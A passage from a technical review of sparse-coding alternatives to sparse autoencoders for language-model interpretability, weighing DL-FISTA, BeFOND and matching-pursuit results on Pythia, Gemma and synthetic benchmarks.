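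### Probes on codes from DL-FISTA

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested DL-FISTA on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M (layer 4, 512 dimensions, 2,048 atoms) and Gemma-2-2B (layer 12, 16,384 atoms). For each of eight text-classification data sets from *SAEBench*, they trained a logistic probe on each method's codes and another on the raw activations. They don't mention selecting latents, so the probes presumably used the complete codes.

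The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over three seeds. The standard errors for Pythia are the paper's standard deviations divided by √3.

| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38 ± 0.04 | 95.79 ± 0.06 |
| SAE codes | 92.21 ± 0.01 | 94.63 ± 0.05 |
| Raw activations | 92.21 ± 0.09 | 95.62 ± 0.04 |

DL-FISTA beats raw activations by 0.17 percentage points on both models. This lead is about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference on Pythia and 2.4 times on Gemma, which is suggestive but not conclusive with three runs per method. On Gemma, DL-FISTA was ahead on six data sets and behind on two, and the difference did not reach two standard errors on any of them. The standard errors reflect only the variation between seeds, not the choice of test texts. With 1,000 test examples per data set on Pythia, the lead is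 about 14 more correct answers out of 8,000.

The lead over the SAE on Gemma is much clearer, averaging 1.16 points and appearing on all eight data sets. About 85% of that lead only offsets the SAE's deficit relative to raw activations. The paper's claim that SAE codes never beat raw activations has one exception, AG News, where the SAE was 0.07 points ahead, well within the error.

Any code that reconstructs activations well should come close to the raw-activation probe. If the reconstruction is Dh, a linear probe with weights w computes

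w·(Dh) = (Dᵀw)·h

so a linear probe on the code can copy any linear probe on the reconstruction. A denser code usually reconstructs better, and would therefore help the probe even if its individual latents meant nothing. A fair comparison needs codes with the same L0, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues report no L0 for any of these codes. On Gemma they compared a TopK SAE, which fixes the number of active latents, with an L1 penalty of 0.1, which doesn't. If DL-FISTA's codes were several times denser, that alone might explain its lead over the SAE.

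The SAE may also have had too little training. The Pythia experiment used 50,000 training tokens, while Heap and colleagues trained their Pythia SAEs on 100 million. DL-FISTA's ability to learn from so little data would still be an advantage, but the comparison wouldn't show that it beats a well-trained SAE. The paper doesn't give the number of training tokens for Gemma.

DL-FISTA also learned its own dictionary, so its advantage could come from a better dictionary, better codes or both. On synthetic data, running FISTA on an SAE's dictionary helped little when the dictionary was poor.

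Most importantly, the training and test texts came from the same distribution, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out. The experiment therefore doesn't test new combinations of concepts, where they expect per-sample inference to help most. They compare their synthetic test to Waterbirds, an image dataset in which the type of bird usually matches the background in the training images but not in the test images. A text version could train a probe for legal language on English contracts, English recipes and French recipes, then test it on French contracts.

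### How BeFOND computes a code

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) changed both how the codes are computed and how the dictionary is learned. Its method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It assumes that each feature is either present or absent and that the activation is the sum of the atoms of the features that are present, plus random noise. The code contains the probability rᵢ that each feature i is present.

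With m features, the exact probabilities require a sum over 2ᵐ combinations. BeFOND instead treats the features as independent once the activation is known and improves their probabilities step by step. It minimises a quantity called free energy, which adds the expected reconstruction error to a penalty for moving away from each feature's prior probability. If the noise has variance one, each step changes the log-odds uᵢ = log(rᵢ / (1 − rᵢ)) in proportion to

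dᵢ·x − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (dᵢ·dⱼ) rⱼ − β(uᵢ − u₀ᵢ)

The first term is the evidence for feature i, and the second sets a threshold for it. The sum makes feature i less likely when another feature j is probably present and its atom overlaps with atom i, because feature j already accounts for some of the evidence. The last term pulls the log-odds back towards their prior value u₀ᵢ with strength β. Unlike matching pursuit, BeFOND can reverse an early choice.

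Statisticians call this kind of competition explaining away, which Vafaii and colleagues illustrate with a wet lawn. Rain wets both the lawn and the roof, while a sprinkler wets only the lawn. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10%. The lawn is equally wet in both observations in the table, but the roof is halfway between dry and wet in one and fully wet in the other. The single-projection encoder is the best one-layer encoder the researchers could fit.

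| Method | Unclear roof: rain | Unclear roof: sprinkler | Wet roof: rain | Wet roof: sprinkler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.961 | 0.033 |
| BeFOND | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.974 | 0.020 |
| Single-projection encoder | 0.218 | 0.139 | 0.958 | 0.064 |

The wet roof makes rain almost certain, and since rain explains the wet lawn, the exact probability that the sprinkler was on falls from 29% to 3%. When the encoder estimates this probability, it can subtract some of the roof's wetness, but always in the same proportion. Its estimate is therefore too low when it is unclear whether the roof is wet, and too high when the roof is wet.

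### What a one-layer encoder cannot match

Vafaii and colleagues prove that this limitation is general. For two features, the exact log-odds of feature 1 rise fastest in the direction

d₁ + c(x)·d₂

where c(x) is the probability of feature 2 if feature 1 is present minus its probability if feature 1 is absent. This difference varies with the activation, so the direction varies too. A latent that applies some function to a single weighted sum w·x can respond only along w. It can't match the exact probability for every activation unless the two atoms are perpendicular or parallel.

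The proposition covers ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, and BatchTopK SAEs with a fixed threshold. It doesn't cover TopK SAEs, in which a latent is active only if its pre-activation is among the k largest. Unlike the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues, it allows for noise and doesn't require more features than dimensions. The lawn example, for instance, has two causes and two measurements.

Like the earlier theorem, however, the proposition concerns exact agreement on every possible activation and does not estimate the gap in a language model. A second result shows that, under certain conditions, running enough BeFOND steps gives probabilities that are closer to the exact ones on average than those from any encoder of this type. When there are more atoms than dimensions and all atoms have equal length, these conditions hold if the atoms are shorter than two standard deviations of the noise. If atoms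 are longer and overlap strongly, the steps can settle on one of several competing explanations, and the guarantee may not apply.

The version that Vafaii and colleagues run on data also differs from the model in these proofs. After each step, the updated probabilities become the new prior, so the original prior loses influence and the same activation counts as new evidence each time. If every step found its exact optimum, 200 steps with β = 1.6, as in the main synthetic experiment, would give one activation the weight of 125 observations. The actual steps are approximate, but the resulting probabilities still do not estimate the exact ones in the proposition.

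### Learning rare features

BeFOND also changes how the atoms learn. With ordinary gradient descent, an atom improves only when its latent is active, so its error shrinks at a rate proportional to how often the feature occurs. Feature frequencies in the synthetic data range from 0.05% to 40%, so the rarest atoms would learn about 800 times more slowly than the most common ones. Adam, the optimiser used to train many SAEs, partly corrects for this. But Vafaii and colleagues show that in a simplified case, the ratio of learning speeds is still at least the square root of the ratio of frequencies, or about 28 here.

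BeFOND uses the natural gradient, which measures an update by how much it changes the model's predictions rather than how far it moves the atoms. In practice, BeFOND divides out how often latents are active, alone and together. In the ideal case, every atom learns at the same rate. The proof assumes that the codes stay fixed during an update and that the prior matches the codes' average statistics, including which latents are active together. Training only approximates the second condition.

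### Results with known features

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on *SynthSAEBench* data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. They gave each method as many atoms as there were features, while the benchmark's original tests used only a quarter as many. The mean-field baseline in the table also has binary latents and improves its codes step by step, but it learns its atoms with Adam.

| Method | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter |
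|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.524 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 |
| BatchTopK, retuned | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.585 |
| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 |
| JumpReLU, retuned | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.729 |
| Matryoshka | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.405 |
| Matryoshka, retuned | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| MP-SAE | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.726 |
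| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 |

The retuned SAEs use a different L0, a learning rate that falls towards the end of training, and measures to keep latents from going unused. In the original JumpReLU runs, about half the latents never responded. Retuning shrank BeFOND's lead in MCC over the best ordinary SAE from 0.25 to 0.04, but its lead in F1 was still more than 0.1, both for all features and for the rarest quarter. The retuned results come from one run each, so small differences among them mean little.

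The MP-SAE recovered the features about as well as the retuned BatchTopK SAE when it had an atom for every feature. In the original *SynthSAEBench* tests, where it had the same 768 dimensions but only 4,096 atoms, its MCC of 0.71 was below those of the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. This supports the earlier suspicion that having fewer atoms than features caused much of its poor performance in those tests.

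Vafaii and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions while keeping 4,096 atoms. BeFOND's MCC stayed at about 0.80 or above from 1,536 dimensions down to 384. With only 256 dimensions, where features overlap most, the ordinary SAEs scored between 0.49 and 0.58 and the MP-SAE scored 0.68. The original benchmark had found that the MP-SAE's features got worse as overlap increased. Here they did too, but much less than those of the ordinary SAEs. Iterative inference did not guarantee a high score, since the mean-field baseline, which also uses it, fell to 0.47.

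### Separating inference from learning

BeFOND changes the type of latent, the inference, the prior and the learning rule at once, so its results alone can't show that more accurate inference gives better features. Two ablations on synthetic data separate the effects of some of these changes.

The ablation that comes closest to isolating inference removed the interactions between features but kept the same learning rate, β and limit on atom length. With 256 dimensions, the MCC was 0.28 without interactions and 0.69 when features could suppress one another. MCC here measures the atoms, so competition during inference helped BeFOND learn a better dictionary. When features could only reinforce one another, nearly all the latents activated and the MCC was again 0.28.

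This result comes from one seed, and it overstates the advantage over an SAE. Without interactions, BeFOND scores each feature by the activation's inner product with that feature's own atom, much like the crude rule in the earlier three-atom example. An SAE's trained encoder can already correct some of the interference. The version with suppression gained only 0.11 to 0.20 over ordinary SAEs of the same size.

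The other ablation kept natural-gradient inference but learned the atoms by ordinary gradient steps. Its MCC was still below 0.50 after 100,000 updates, while the version that used natural gradients for both inference and learning reached 0.50 after 1,000. Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so the versions differ in more than the learning rule, but the result suggests that BeFOND's inference can't produce a good dictionary without a suitable learning rule. This agrees with Barin-Pacela and colleagues' conclusion that learning the dictionary is the harder problem.

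### BeFOND on Gemma-2-2B

Vafaii and colleagues used language-model activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 atoms. They trained BeFOND and their baselines on 50 million tokens, after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction. They also tested Gemma Scope, JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on up to 8 billion tokens without this rescaling. They evaluated single-latent probing on 113 classification tasks and editing with RAVEL.

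The table shows the results for 524,288 atoms.

| Method | Training tokens | Single-latent accuracy | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Ordinary SAE | 50 million | 0.774 (Matryoshka) | 0.748 (BatchTopK) |
| Mean-field with Adam | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| Gemma Scope | 8 billion | 0.7735 | 0.7555 |

With a dictionary of 524,288 atoms, BeFOND's accuracy in single-latent probing was 0.015 higher than the Matryoshka SAE's. This difference is probably real, because Chanin's threshold for scoring noise on this kind of test is 0.004 and the standard deviation between training runs is about 0.002. With 16,384 atoms, the lead was only about 0.003. BeFOND's accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.789 between the two sizes, while the Matryoshka SAE's rose by about 0.006. The differences were also smaller when the probe could use five latents, and other measures of probing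 performance ranked the methods differently at different dictionary sizes.

The RAVEL result is stronger. BeFOND scored highest at every dictionary size, and its score rose from 0.786 to 0.827. With the largest dictionary, it beat the BatchTopK SAE at both changing the intended attribute (0.800 versus 0.719) and leaving the others unchanged (0.854 versus 0.776). Both methods' overall scores are well above 0.5, which is what an edit that does nothing would score.

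BeFOND reached Gemma Scope's single-latent accuracy after about 6 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 8 billion used for Gemma Scope. The Matryoshka SAE also matched Gemma Scope, with 50 million tokens. Reaching this accuracy evidently takes much less data than Gemma Scope had, so the match doesn't show that BeFOND had learned an equally complete dictionary. The comparison is also limited because Gemma Scope dates from 2024 and uses different preprocessing.

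BeFOND cuts training data more than it cuts computation. Training took 12 to 14 times as long as for a BatchTopK SAE on the same number of tokens. Training on 6 million tokens would therefore take about as long as training a BatchTopK SAE on 80 million, still far below 8 billion. BeFOND also needs repeated steps at inference, ten per activation in these tests.

The main comparison on Gemma doesn't report reconstruction error, so it doesn't show whether BeFOND came closer to the optimum of the usual sparse-coding objective. BeFOND minimises a different objective, and its binary latents have no separate weights for the strength of a feature. Its features could be better even if its reconstructions were worse, as happened with the Matryoshka SAE on synthetic data. The comparison also includes no auto-interpretability scores or raw-activation probe, so it can show that BeFOND improves on other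 SAEs in these tests, but not that people would find its latents easier to understand or that it would beat the simpler methods.

The mean-field baseline took 20 inference steps per activation but did worse than the ordinary SAEs on both tests, so iterative inference was not enough to produce good features on Gemma either. Poor training may be partly responsible, since the baseline's RAVEL scores also varied much more between runs.

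### Other tests on language models

Earlier attempts also produced mixed results. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), Chanin trained the MP-SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens. The encoder added latents until the reconstruction error fell below a threshold, so the number of active latents (L0) varied between activations. It also stopped if it selected the same latent repeatedly or reached a maximum number of steps.

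According to Vafaii and colleagues, these MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs but did worse at sparse probing and took much longer to train. Chanin advised against them as a first choice for practical work. The results follow the same pattern as those on synthetic data with too few atoms, and they resemble DB-KSVD's results on image models. A dictionary of 32,000 atoms may still be much too small for Gemma, so the MP-SAE might improve with a larger one.

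Sun, Wang and Hu tested the encoder more directly in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). According to Vafaii and colleagues, the paper refined the codes of trained SAEs with ISTA, the slower relative of FISTA. For BatchTopK SAEs, the extra steps improved reconstruction but hardly changed the probing scores. This is close to the ideal test of inference, because the dictionary stays the same and only the codes improve. The result suggests that the encoder's errors weren't limiting these probes.

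The same study's other results are mixed. Replacing the encoder entirely with ISTA worsened feature splitting, the division of one concept among several latents, for TopK SAEs on Gemma. It also increased the number of unused latents in standard SAEs on Pythia. On Pythia-160M, however, full or partial per-sample inference made interventions on latents more selective and generally improved scores for controlling the model's output. The selectivity test appears to be TPP, which did not correlate with feature quality in Chanin's synthetic check at its usual setting. The improvement in control is therefore more promising than the improvement in selectivity.

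Sun and colleagues also proposed LocA-SAE, which divides the work among groups of encoders instead of refining each code. It left no latents unused on Gemma, but its probing scores were lower than the standard SAE's, so having more active latents doesn't necessarily make them more useful.

### What better codes could fix

These experiments make it possible to judge how far better codes could remove the likely causes of the negative results on SAEs.

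Better sparse coding can probably recover some of the information that SAEs lose in reconstruction. On Gemma, Barin-Pacela and colleagues' probes scored about one percentage point lower on average with SAE codes than with raw activations, but no lower with DL-FISTA's codes. This would be a real improvement if the two kinds of code had a similar L0. But recovering all the information would only let a probe on codes match one on raw activations. To beat raw activations by a useful margin, the codes must also make the concept easier to learn, and the evidence that they do is a lead of 0.17 points.

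A solver used only at inference can't fix wrong or missing dictionary atoms, which may be why ISTA barely changed the probing scores. A solver can help during training, as BeFOND's competition between features did on synthetic data. The learning rule may matter at least as much as the solver, especially for rare concepts. Smith and colleagues' data on harmful requests would be good for testing this, because a learning rule that gives rare features more weight might make better use of the prompts they added to their SAEs' training data.

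If the atoms are sound but the codes are wrong, a solver is the right remedy. There is little evidence so far that this caused the negative results, at least on familiar data. It may still explain why Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes often did worse on altered test texts. To check, researchers could recompute the codes for both training and test texts with a solver, keeping the dictionary and L0 the same, and retrain the probes. If the scores didn't improve, the encoder would be an unlikely cause. If they did, the next step would be a test with withheld combinations of concepts.

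On Europarl, one of the eight data sets in the DL-FISTA experiment, the raw-activation probe was already 99.94% accurate on Gemma, so no sparse code could improve on it by much. A better solver also can't improve the direction used in ordinary steering, because that direction doesn't depend on the code.

Unlike probing, RAVEL copies latent values from one activation to another, so errors in either code can spoil the edit. This may be why BeFOND's advantage was larger on RAVEL than in probing. But all the methods in Vafaii and colleagues' main comparison learn sparse codes. A harder test would compare BeFOND with a simple method that learns a direction for each attribute from labelled examples.
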